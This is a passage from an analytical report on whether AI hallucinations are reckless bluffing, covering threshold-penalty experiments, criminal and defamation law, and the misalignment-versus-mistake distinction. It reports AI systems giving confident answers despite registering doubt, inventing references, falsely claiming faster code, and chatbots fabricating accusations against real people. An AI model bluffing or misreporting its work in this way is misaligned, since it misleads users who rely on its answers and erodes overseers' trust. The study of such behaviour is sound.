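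The best-known figures on doubt written in a model's reasoning concern o1-preview, a 2024 model. Futurism's *Scheming AI* reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.8% of its responses as deceptive. The monitor found hallucinations in just over half a percent of all responses, and in about two-thirds of these the reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was wrong. That share can't be applied to hallucinations in general, because a monitor looking for deception will miss errors whose reasoning contains no sign of it. OpenAI said the apparently intentional cases arose mainly when users asked for references that the model couldn't look up. Invented references are therefore the best-documented candidates for bluffing, while false statements about familiar people more often look like honest errors.

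## Whether models guess less when told that errors cost points

A model that registers doubt and answers anyway may be following a policy of guessing, or it may be unable to use its doubt to decide when to abstain. Researchers can test this by telling the model how many points it loses for an error. If the model then abstains more, as students do in exams that deduct marks for errors, its usual guessing is a policy, because it was already able to abstain.

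Passing this test is more informative than failing it. To pass, a model must abstain more when the penalty for errors is higher, and mainly on questions it would have got wrong. If a model keeps guessing, its tendency to guess may be too strong for one sentence in a prompt to override. But the model may also have misapplied the rule, or been unable to distinguish its doubtful answers from the rest.

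### Open rubrics and behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions are scored. Evaluators have usually applied error penalties after the model has answered, so the model had no chance to adapt. For a confidence threshold of 75%, Kalai and colleagues told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold, and that an abstention would count as 75% correct. This is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. When errors carried no penalty, they told it never to abstain.

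A model that follows such rules well has behavioural calibration. This differs from ordinary calibration in that it concerns which questions the model answers, not how confident it is. At a threshold of 75%, more than 75% of the answers it gives should be right, and fewer than 75% of the answers it withholds would have been right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adds a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Raising the threshold should never make a model answer a question it declined at a lower one.

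### The *Nature* experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question without a rubric, and then with a rubric that set the penalty for an error at 0, 1, 3 or 9. They also tested the consistency check from their argument about developers, in which a model abstains when its two answers disagree. Abstaining has no benefit when the rubric sets the penalty at 0, so in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead. GPT-4.1 graded all the responses.

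The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5. The guide and the article give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so one of them probably misnames the model.

The table shows average scores per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

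| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Rubric, L = 0 | Rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy in the first column, but with a rubric it raises every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while ordinary accuracy grading discourages them.

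However, an unannounced penalty would encourage them too. In the second column, the check raised every score at a penalty of 1 even when the models had no rubric. Announcing the rule helps because one system can then abstain when errors lose points and guess when they do not. The small gains at a penalty of 0 come from choosing between two answers, which has little to do with admitting uncertainty.

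We can test whether guessing is a policy by comparing the models' scores at a penalty of 1 before and after the prompt stated the rule, leaving out the check. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. Abstaining at random would have pulled these scores towards zero. Unless the rule also improved their answers, the models must have withheld more wrong answers than right ones. They already had some ability to do this, and used it more once the prompt stated the penalty.

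Claude Opus 4.5 also guessed more when instructed never to abstain. Judging by its scores, it abstained on about a third of the questions when it had no rubric. With the instruction, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

The results at higher penalties are much less encouraging. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. Yet without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

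Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to strong overconfidence. But the consistency check still improved the scores, so the models had access to some of the information they needed. Even when the prompt stated the penalty for errors, they gave answers that they would have contradicted on a second attempt.

### Penalties that models ignored

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models barely responded to penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer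 over no answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, obtained similar results from ten models with penalties between 0.1 and 100. They also asked each model how confident it was. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. The model answered anyway, although the threshold for answering was at least 91%, and its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When the researchers withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold, all ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero because the models were overconfident.

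GPT-5-mini can abstain, since it did so on 63% of SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' test without any mention of a penalty. Wang and colleagues may have discouraged abstention by asking for the model's "best answer" after stating the scores, which sounds like a request to guess. In a second version of the prompt, they added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough but kept the request for a best answer, and the models' behavior still hardly changed.

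*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) is weaker evidence of failure. It compared a scoring rule that justified answering above 25% confidence with one that required 80%. One model answered 100% of the questions under the first rule and 99.8% under the second, and another answered 99.2% and 98.4%. But both models were right on more than 80% of the questions they answered, so answering nearly everything still earned them a positive score.

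### Prompts that made models hold back

Kumaran and colleagues had more success by breaking the decision into steps. In their multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, they told models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right, give that answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking a more knowledgeable model for help. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100%.

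GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it gave became more accurate. Its confidence affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. If anything, it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to abstain or answer at a threshold of about 46%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

The same prompt mostly failed with Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that worked best. Selecting a prompt this way can show that Gemma is able to abstain, but not that it would do so for an ordinary user who mentioned a threshold.

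Telling models to be careful without giving numbers also has very uneven effects. In an earlier part of the same study, researchers used a prompt that warned models to avoid errors and included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Abstention rates across four models ranged from 27% to 82%. GPT-4o chose which questions to skip only slightly better than chance.

*Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) reports that models were better at choosing when to abstain in a different kind of task. Models asked to speed up a program may rewrite code they can't improve and then claim that it runs faster. In the control condition, they always rewrote such code. With a penalty prompt that set a 90% confidence threshold, they left it alone in 44.4% of cases. Claude and GPT models averaged 53%, and Gemini models 27%. The models never declined when a real improvement was possible.

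### Wording and numbers

Models may abstain more simply because the prompt mentions abstention, so a rise in abstention doesn't prove that they are following the stated threshold. Moon separated the two effects in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using the wording from the *Nature* experiment. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. An extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

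Changing the threshold had almost no effect by comparison. With the extra line, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

*I-CALM* (2026) tested a prompt that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 70%. The threshold would be 50% if "I don't know" earned nothing. According to Moon, the study found that models' decisions depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that it matters whether abstaining earns anything, not how much it earns.

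Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain why the models ignored the threshold. Moon also showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give that answer under the stated rule. On Moon's measure, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Some models also weighed their own view of the answer, which complicates the result. The models did somewhat better, at 0.182, when the problem contained no actual question, so they had some ability to compare two percentages.

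Even so, the models abstained selectively. With the extra line, they answered only 7–9% of the questions and got 81–84% of those right. When they had to answer every question, they got 35–61% right, depending on the model. Even small models can therefore withhold most of their doubtful answers after one added sentence, although they also withhold many correct ones.

This favours the view that ordinary guessing is partly a policy. Most of the models can abstain selectively when given a suitable prompt, but they usually do so less without one. They are much worse at adjusting how often they abstain to match a stated penalty for errors, which seems to be a real limitation.

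Wording doesn't explain every failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues' prompts also allowed abstention and asked models to maximize their expected score. The type of question may matter too, since their questions and Wang and colleagues' mostly required working something out, whereas SimpleQA tests factual recall. Writing out a solution may make a model more confident in its answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found a weak response on hard maths problems, where leading models adapted to a rising threshold more slowly than models trained to do so.

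### Questions that state no penalty

Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so Kalai and colleagues also see a use for tests without a rubric. If evaluators can agree on suitable scores, such tests could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. For example, someone asking how many people a lift can carry shouldn't have to add that a wrong answer would be dangerous.

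Models might also learn to be cautious only when they see a rubric. Kalai and colleagues argue that stated rules would instead let models distinguish an exam from everyday life, as people do. But an open-rubric score measures only what a model does when the rule is stated, so a model could score well at every penalty and still guess confidently in ordinary conversation.

A model trained to behave this way may not do so when the threshold or the wording of the prompt changes. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and to answer every question that came without a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered 93–94%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model respond more sensibly to the number, but adding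 the same sentence still made it answer 93% of questions.

After training, the model abstained less often on questions without a threshold, as expected, because Moon had trained it to answer all such questions. But a developer who kept today's accuracy tests and added open-rubric ones would be setting much the same targets.

Moon used one training method and mainly one model, so other methods may produce more robust caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also had difficulty teaching one model to respond to different penalties. When they varied the penalty in the prompt during training, the model's abstention rate on maths problems changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties. The rate differed by 34 points across separate models that were each trained for a single penalty.

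A company could state a threshold in the instructions it places before every conversation, so that users don't have to. It would then have to check that the model stayed cautious when users phrased their questions differently or asked for a short reply.

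## Whether guessing while unsure is reckless

A model that registers doubt and could abstain, but answers anyway, seems reckless in the everyday sense, because the listener bears the risk of a wrong answer. Lawyers have defined recklessness carefully because a defendant's guilt can depend on whether he was reckless or only careless. A chatbot can't be a defendant, but their definitions are useful here because they separate what a speaker wants from what he knows and what he risks.

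### Recklessness in criminal law

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines four kinds of culpability. Suppose a man tells a friend that a poisonous wild mushroom is safe to eat. He acts purposely if his aim is to poison the friend. He acts knowingly if he has some other aim but is aware that the friend is practically certain to be poisoned. He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the mushroom is poisonous. He acts negligently if he should be aware of that risk but isn't.

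Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation, so a small lapse is neither. Taking even a large risk need not be reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the code's drafting notes, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient but reasonably thinks there is no safer option. According to the notes, no formula can settle which risks are unjustifiable, and the jury has to decide.

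Under the code, a court considers the defendant's state of mind separately for each element of an offence. This matters for statements because being false is different from being harmful. A speaker can be almost sure that a statement is false but see no danger in it, or be fairly confident that it is true but know that an error could kill someone.

### Recklessness about the truth

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords considered when a false statement is fraudulent. A tramway company's prospectus had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. It actually needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, and an investor sued the directors for deceit. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He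 thought the third case was an instance of the second, since nobody indifferent to the truth of a statement can really believe it.

The directors won because they had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell thought that someone who forms a belief carelessly may deserve blame but has not committed fraud. Very weak grounds for a claim can be evidence that the speaker never believed it, and a speaker who deliberately avoids learning the facts has no honest belief either. Motive is irrelevant, so a speaker can commit fraud without meaning to cheat anyone.

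Lord Herschell also distinguished ignorance from conscious ignorance. Anyone who innocently says something false is ignorant of the truth, but a fraudulent speaker knows he is ignorant and asserts the statement anyway.

American defamation law has a similar test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read on television a union member's claim that the union's president had given money to a deputy sheriff named Thompson. The claim was false, and Thompson sued. To win, a public official must prove "actual malice", which despite its name means only that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Louisiana's highest court found St. Amant reckless because he had relied on one man's affidavit without checking with people at the union office.

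The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a speaker is reckless only if he "in fact" "entertained serious doubts", even if a prudent person would have checked first, and nothing showed that St. Amant had any doubts. The justices acknowledged the objection that this test rewards ignorance, since a publisher who never inquires may never doubt, but they accepted that result to protect speech about public officials. They added that a defendant who made the story up will have trouble persuading anyone that he believed it. Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to check.

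### The argument and its premises

Applied to a language model, the argument for recklessness has five premises:

1. The model registers a substantial chance that its answer is wrong.
2. It states the answer without a hedge.
3. It could have abstained.
4. The listener will rely on the answer.
5. Nothing justifies the risk.

If all five are true of the same answer, then giving that answer is reckless.

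The evidence supports premise 1 for some hallucinations but not others. It is strongest for invented references, where a model has sometimes written in its reasoning that it couldn't look them up. It is weakest for errors about familiar subjects, such as the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed to Andrej Karpathy. Premise 1 also requires the model to doubt the particular answer, and a model can explain that language models hallucinate without being aware of a specific error.

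Premise 2 is true of every hallucination by definition. Premise 3 is usually true of recent chatbots, most of which can abstain selectively when the prompt invites them to. It would be false of a base model that has only learned to continue lists and never declines. Premise 3 is also stronger than the argument needs, because a model that answered "I think it's 3 July, but I'm not sure" would remove much of the risk without abstaining.

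The best-known defamation case about a chatbot depended partly on premise 4. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. After he tried the same link twice more, it told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Thyagarajan's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) points out that the complaint didn't mention Walters.

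Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read OpenAI's disclaimers, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Other people have less reason to be suspicious. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, expects the reasoning in Walters's case to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. In May 2026, a Munich court rejected the defence that users should verify AI Overviews themselves. The court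 thought an overview reads as a complete answer and carries no visible warning, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026).

A general disclaimer is also a poor substitute for a hedge, because the same warning under every answer doesn't help readers identify the doubtful ones.

Recklessness doesn't require that anyone rely on the answer, only that the speaker knows the listener may well do so. A drunk driver is reckless even if he hits nobody. A model often has good evidence in the conversation that the listener may rely on its answer, for example when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child. But the experiments on registered uncertainty measured only doubt about answers, so there is less support for the claim that models are aware of this reliance.

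### When a guess is worth the risk

Whether premise 5 holds depends on what the listener could gain or lose. A higher benchmark score can't justify misleading a listener, just as winning a bet can't justify speeding. The confidence threshold from the scoring arithmetic, L/(1 + L), still applies if L is the real harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one.

But a model can usually answer and add a hedge, so comparing an answer with silence is too generous to the bluff. Suppose a hedge would lead the listener to check the answer, at a cost c, while an unchecked error would do harm H. If the answer has probability p of being right, leaving out the hedge is worthwhile only if

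c > (1 − p)H

If an answer is 90% likely to be right, stating it without a hedge is justified only when checking it would be more than a tenth as bad as an error. Unlike the surgeon, who had no safer option, a model can nearly always say that it isn't sure. Bluffing is therefore hard to justify unless checking is a lot of work or errors are almost harmless. This assumes that listeners trust plain answers and check hedged ones. If a model hedged everything, people would soon learn to ignore its hedges, so it should hedge only the answers it has reason to doubt.

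### What a plain statement implies

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. If someone holds one of a million lottery tickets, a friend who hasn't seen the result shouldn't tell her flatly, "You lost," because the friend doesn't know that, even though it is almost certainly true. Williamson's rule also explains why "How do you know?" is a natural challenge to almost any statement.

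Critics think the rule is too strict. Matt Weiner proposed in 2005 that an assertion need only be true, which would permit an experienced commander to predict when the enemy will attack. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2007 that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement, even if she doesn't believe it. Her example is a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it to her pupils because the evidence supports it. The teacher does nothing wrong, although she doesn't believe what she says and so can't know it.

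Lackey's rule is the easiest to apply to language models because it concerns the grounds for a statement and can be applied without settling whether the model has beliefs. A randomly guessed birthday fails both Lackey's rule and Williamson's, and would satisfy Weiner's only if it happened to be right. The rules differ on better guesses. Williamson's lottery example suggests that no probability short of certainty is enough by itself, whereas a true answer given with 60% confidence would satisfy Weiner's rule.

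Breaking one of these rules isn't necessarily reckless. Someone who says a café is open, unaware that it closed for good this morning, breaks Williamson's rule but isn't to blame. The rules matter here because they describe what listeners assume. Lord Herschell made much the same point in *Derry v Peek* when he wrote that a listener will suppose the speaker at least believes the statement, even if the speaker doesn't know it to be true. A bluff misleads because the listener makes this assumption and it is false.

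### Four guesses

A speaker who guesses a stranger's birthday at random should think the date 99.7% likely to be wrong. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it doesn't exist. By this standard, saying "3 July" is closer to knowingly stating a falsehood than to being reckless about the truth. It also fails Lord Herschell's test, because the speaker doesn't believe the date is right.

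The Astral Codex Ten post accepts that such answers are the model's real best guess. Its writer still likes the idea of calling them lies, but gave it up after friends objected. That may be a fair point about the word "lie", but it doesn't excuse the answer, because "I don't know" was also available and true. A wrong birthday rarely hurts anyone, though, so the model may be badly at fault for risking a false statement but hardly at fault for risking harm. All this assumes that the model registers how likely it is to be wrong, which three different dates from DeepSeek-V3 don't prove.

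An answer that is 60% likely to be right is harder to classify. The *St. Amant* opinion describes the doubt required for recklessness both as "serious doubts" and as awareness of "probable falsity". A 60% answer arguably fits the first phrase but not the second, because it is more likely true than false. Lord Herschell's test doesn't settle this either, since people disagree about whether 60% confidence amounts to belief.

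The stakes are a better guide to whether a guess is reckless. With a 60% chance of being right, answering is better than abstaining if the harm from an error is less than one and a half times the benefit of a right answer. Guessing at those odds is fine in a pub quiz. But if a traveller asks which platform the last train leaves from, "Platform 4, I think, but check the board" only requires her to glance at the board, while a plain "Platform 4" gives her a 40% chance of spending the night at the station. Leaving out the hedge is unjustified, though a jury might consider the lapse too minor to call reckless.

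A drug dose that the model is 90% confident in is the reverse of the birthday case. Most people would count 90% confidence as belief, so an unhedged answer would probably not be fraudulent under *Derry v Peek* or show serious doubts under *St. Amant*. Yet a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous overdose is a substantial risk, and checking the dose may take only a minute. At 90% confidence, an unhedged answer is better than abstaining only if an error does less than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an overdose could easily do more harm than that. A model that registered both the doubt and the danger would be reckless about harm, even though its answer was probably true.

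Circumstances can change this verdict even if the probability stays the same. If the patient is in immediate danger, nobody can reach a doctor or a reference book, and doing nothing would be worse, the model is in the surgeon's position. It should give the dose and say how sure it is.

In the fourth case, a user asks for a best guess at the title of a half-remembered film. She knows the answer will be a guess, so even a title with a 3% chance of being right, given without a caveat, doesn't mislead her. For the same reason, the wrong answers GPT-5-mini gave on SimpleQA when researchers told it to guess aren't evidence of recklessness. But the user's request covers only the title. If the model supports it with an invented quotation from a review, she has no reason to think the quotation is also a guess.

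### Exams, awareness and habit

Guessing in an exam is normally harmless because the examiner already knows the answer, expects some candidates to guess and won't act on what they write. If a model treats every question as an exam question, perhaps its guesses are equally innocent.

But even exams don't permit every kind of guess. The Astral Codex Ten post describes guessing "C" on multiple-choice tests, which some of the author's classmates considered dishonest. The author never wrote "Thomas Edison" for every invention, despite estimating it would be right about a tenth of the time. The post also imagines an essay on the cotton gin that cites a made-up book by a historian called John Smith. Most teachers would treat that citation as cheating, because citing a source implies having seen it.

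A person asking about his own medicine is not an examiner. A model that took him for one would be mistaken about its situation, and under section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the awareness that recklessness requires. The exam defence therefore depends on evidence that the model represents its users as examiners. The post's simpler explanation is that models carry strategies they learned in training into ordinary use. A habit of guessing can carry over in this way without any belief about exams.

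A more fundamental objection is that recklessness requires conscious disregard, and nobody has shown that language models are conscious. This would end the argument if "consciously" were taken literally, but the code uses the word more narrowly, to distinguish people who noticed a risk from people who didn't. The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary accordingly describes negligence as inadvertent. Courts can't observe a defendant's experience, so they infer doubt from evidence such as whether he made the story up.

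One could likewise call a model aware of a risk if it registers uncertainty in a way that can affect its behaviour, as the experiments suggest GPT-4o and Gemma do. In this functional sense, a model can be reckless without being conscious. Such recklessness would be enough to predict the model's behaviour and decide how to correct it, but not to justify resentment or punishment, which may well make sense only for beings that have experiences.

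Recklessness also doesn't require an intention to mislead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention without mentioning consciousness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, so that if the outcome were going to happen anyway, some other action would serve the agent just as well. Suppose right-or-wrong scoring has trained a model to guess. If the listener were going to end up with a false belief anyway, the model would have just as much reason to guess, because the guess might still be right and earn the point. The false belief is therefore an unintended side effect.

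Confident wording may be different. If human raters reward answers that convince them, the wording helps the model earn reward partly by convincing the listener. Sounding sure would help less if the listener were going to be convinced anyway. By this definition, a guess could be unintentionally misleading even if its confident tone is intentional.

Guessing can be reckless even if it is a trained habit, though one might object that it is a reflex and so involves no disregard of risk. The *Model Penal Code* excludes reflexes and convulsions from voluntary acts, but it treats a movement as voluntary if it results from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". A driver who never looks before pulling out can't excuse himself by saying that it's a habit.

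A habit, unlike a reflex, can respond to reasons. Most of the models that researchers tested guessed less under a suitable prompt, which suggests that their guessing is a habit. But they adjusted poorly to the size of the penalty, so the habit seems crude. The answer about Karpathy was closer to a reflex, because the familiar name suppressed the features that would have made the model decline to answer.

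### The developer's share

A developer chooses the rewards, tests the model and decides to release it, so perhaps any recklessness is the developer's. American courts have looked for fault in the company, not the model. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove that OpenAI acted with actual malice. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required clear and convincing evidence that the company knew the statements were false or likely to be false.

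AEI reports that Judge Tracie Cason found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however much care they took. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading, and Walters didn't rebut this. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

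The exchange would look worse if Riehl had been dealing with a human researcher. If the researcher had said he couldn't open the document and then, when pressed, described its contents, his claim of good faith would be hard to believe, for the reason the Supreme Court gave about fabricated stories. In this respect, the evidence of recklessness was stronger against ChatGPT than against anyone at OpenAI. It still isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT's remark about links may have been a stock reply unrelated to its later confidence.

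Goldman, a law professor, thinks Walters's claim was too weak for the ruling to settle much. He also warns that if courts judge companies by industry standards, a dominant company like OpenAI will in effect set its own. An outside brief in the case proposed a more demanding approach. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, the brief argued that knowing about the general risk of hallucination shouldn't be enough for liability, but that a plaintiff could succeed by identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the output. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check could be one such design. ChatGPT gave Riehl incompatible replies about whether it could read the complaint, so a system that compared them might have declined to summarize it.

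A company's legal position is weaker once someone has told it about a specific falsehood. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model, or in failing to correct false statements after notice. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault. He alleges that he had complained to Google publicly since 2023 and that its legal department had received two letters before the first of the 22 statements.

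On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. The judge said Walters's case was different because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, whereas Starbuck only had to show at this stage that his claim was possible. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. The judge thought it possible that those people had received the letters and done nothing.

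The judge also declined to disregard Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had "admitted" to a deliberate bias against him. Such an admission would be weak evidence by itself at trial, because a model that invents criminal convictions can also invent a confession. She still treated the output as evidence about Google's state of mind, and didn't ask whether the model itself had been reckless.

The Munich ruling shows that a court can hold a company liable without finding anyone reckless. In LG München I (2026), the regional court barred Google from repeating false claims linking a publisher to scams, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Vetrugno explains that the court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement because the system had composed new claims instead of listing links. German law doesn't require proof of fault for this kind of injunction. *Google pushes back against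 major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider similar questions in another case, from Hamm.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour a related approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that rules that depend on intention could let harmful uses of AI escape liability, because present AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. They want courts to apply objective standards instead, such as reasonable care, and to hold the people who design and use the programs responsible.

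In one way, it is easier to argue that developers are reckless than that models are, because people can clearly be conscious of a risk. Companies measure how often their models answer wrongly, and they sell those models to people who will rely on them. They can also score abstentions above errors in training, which greatly reduced wrong answers in Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiments.

It is harder to show that the risk is unjustified. The more cautious models in those experiments also gave fewer right answers. In a brainstorming tool, that loss may matter more than the errors, but it would matter much less in a tool for looking up drug doses. If a company knowingly trained a drug-dose tool to guess even though a safer method was available, there would be a good case for calling the company reckless, whatever the model itself registered.

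Developers also influence how much doubt a model registers, which is a reason not to judge only the model. If recklessness depended only on whether the model had serious doubts, a company could make its model count as less reckless by training it to be overconfident, without making its answers more reliable. Under a standard of reasonable care, that overconfidence would count against the company.

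## Misalignment or mistake: applying a test based on what the AI knows

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. It sorts harms into four areas of risk, partly by what the AI knew, because different causes need different remedies. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm. Structural risks arise from the interactions of many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The other two areas, misalignment and mistakes, concern what the AI itself does.

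Misalignment occurs when an AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In Shah and colleagues' example, which is close to a bluff, an AI gives confident answers that it knows are incorrect but that stand up to checking by human overseers. A mistake occurs when a short sequence of outputs causes harm that the developer didn't intend and the AI didn't know would result. For instance, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

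The AI in the first example knows that its answers are wrong, whereas a model that makes up a birthday knows at most that the date is doubtful. Its bluff therefore falls somewhere between the two examples.

The classification affects what a developer would do next. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making the AI more capable, checking its actions before they take effect, releasing it in stages and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training, with monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. They add that a harm can belong to more than one of the four areas, or to none.

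### What counts as knowing

In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that their definition of misalignment relies on "a very expansive notion" of knowing. It includes a learned "instinctive" bias and cases where training has led a model to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. The AI doesn't have to hide anything, so misalignment in this sense is much broader than deception.

Later in the paper, they give a more precise version, in which an AI's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or in its training. The AI needn't be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. An extrinsic reason lies in the AI's surroundings. If an AI tells a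 joke about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told the AI about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

By design, this definition does not distinguish between information that a researcher can decode and information that the model can use. It is better suited to preventing harm than to deciding whether a model is to blame, because an overseer who can read a warning signal can act on it even if the model doesn't.

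It is also unclear what the AI has to "know" about a hallucination. On a narrow reading, the model must contain information that the particular answer is likely to be wrong. On a wide reading, the error only needs to have a cause in the model or its training that the designers wouldn't endorse. The table applies both readings, and the ordinary sense of the word, to five hallucinations.

| Hallucination | Ordinary sense | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
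|---|---|---|---|
| A reference invented after the model wrote that it couldn't look any up | Known | Known | Known |
| A random birthday for an obscure person | Unclear | Usually known | Known |
| The paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy | Not known | Unclear | Known |
| A common misconception learned from false training text | Not known | Probably not known | Known |
| The name of an official who left office after training ended | Not known | Not known | Not known |

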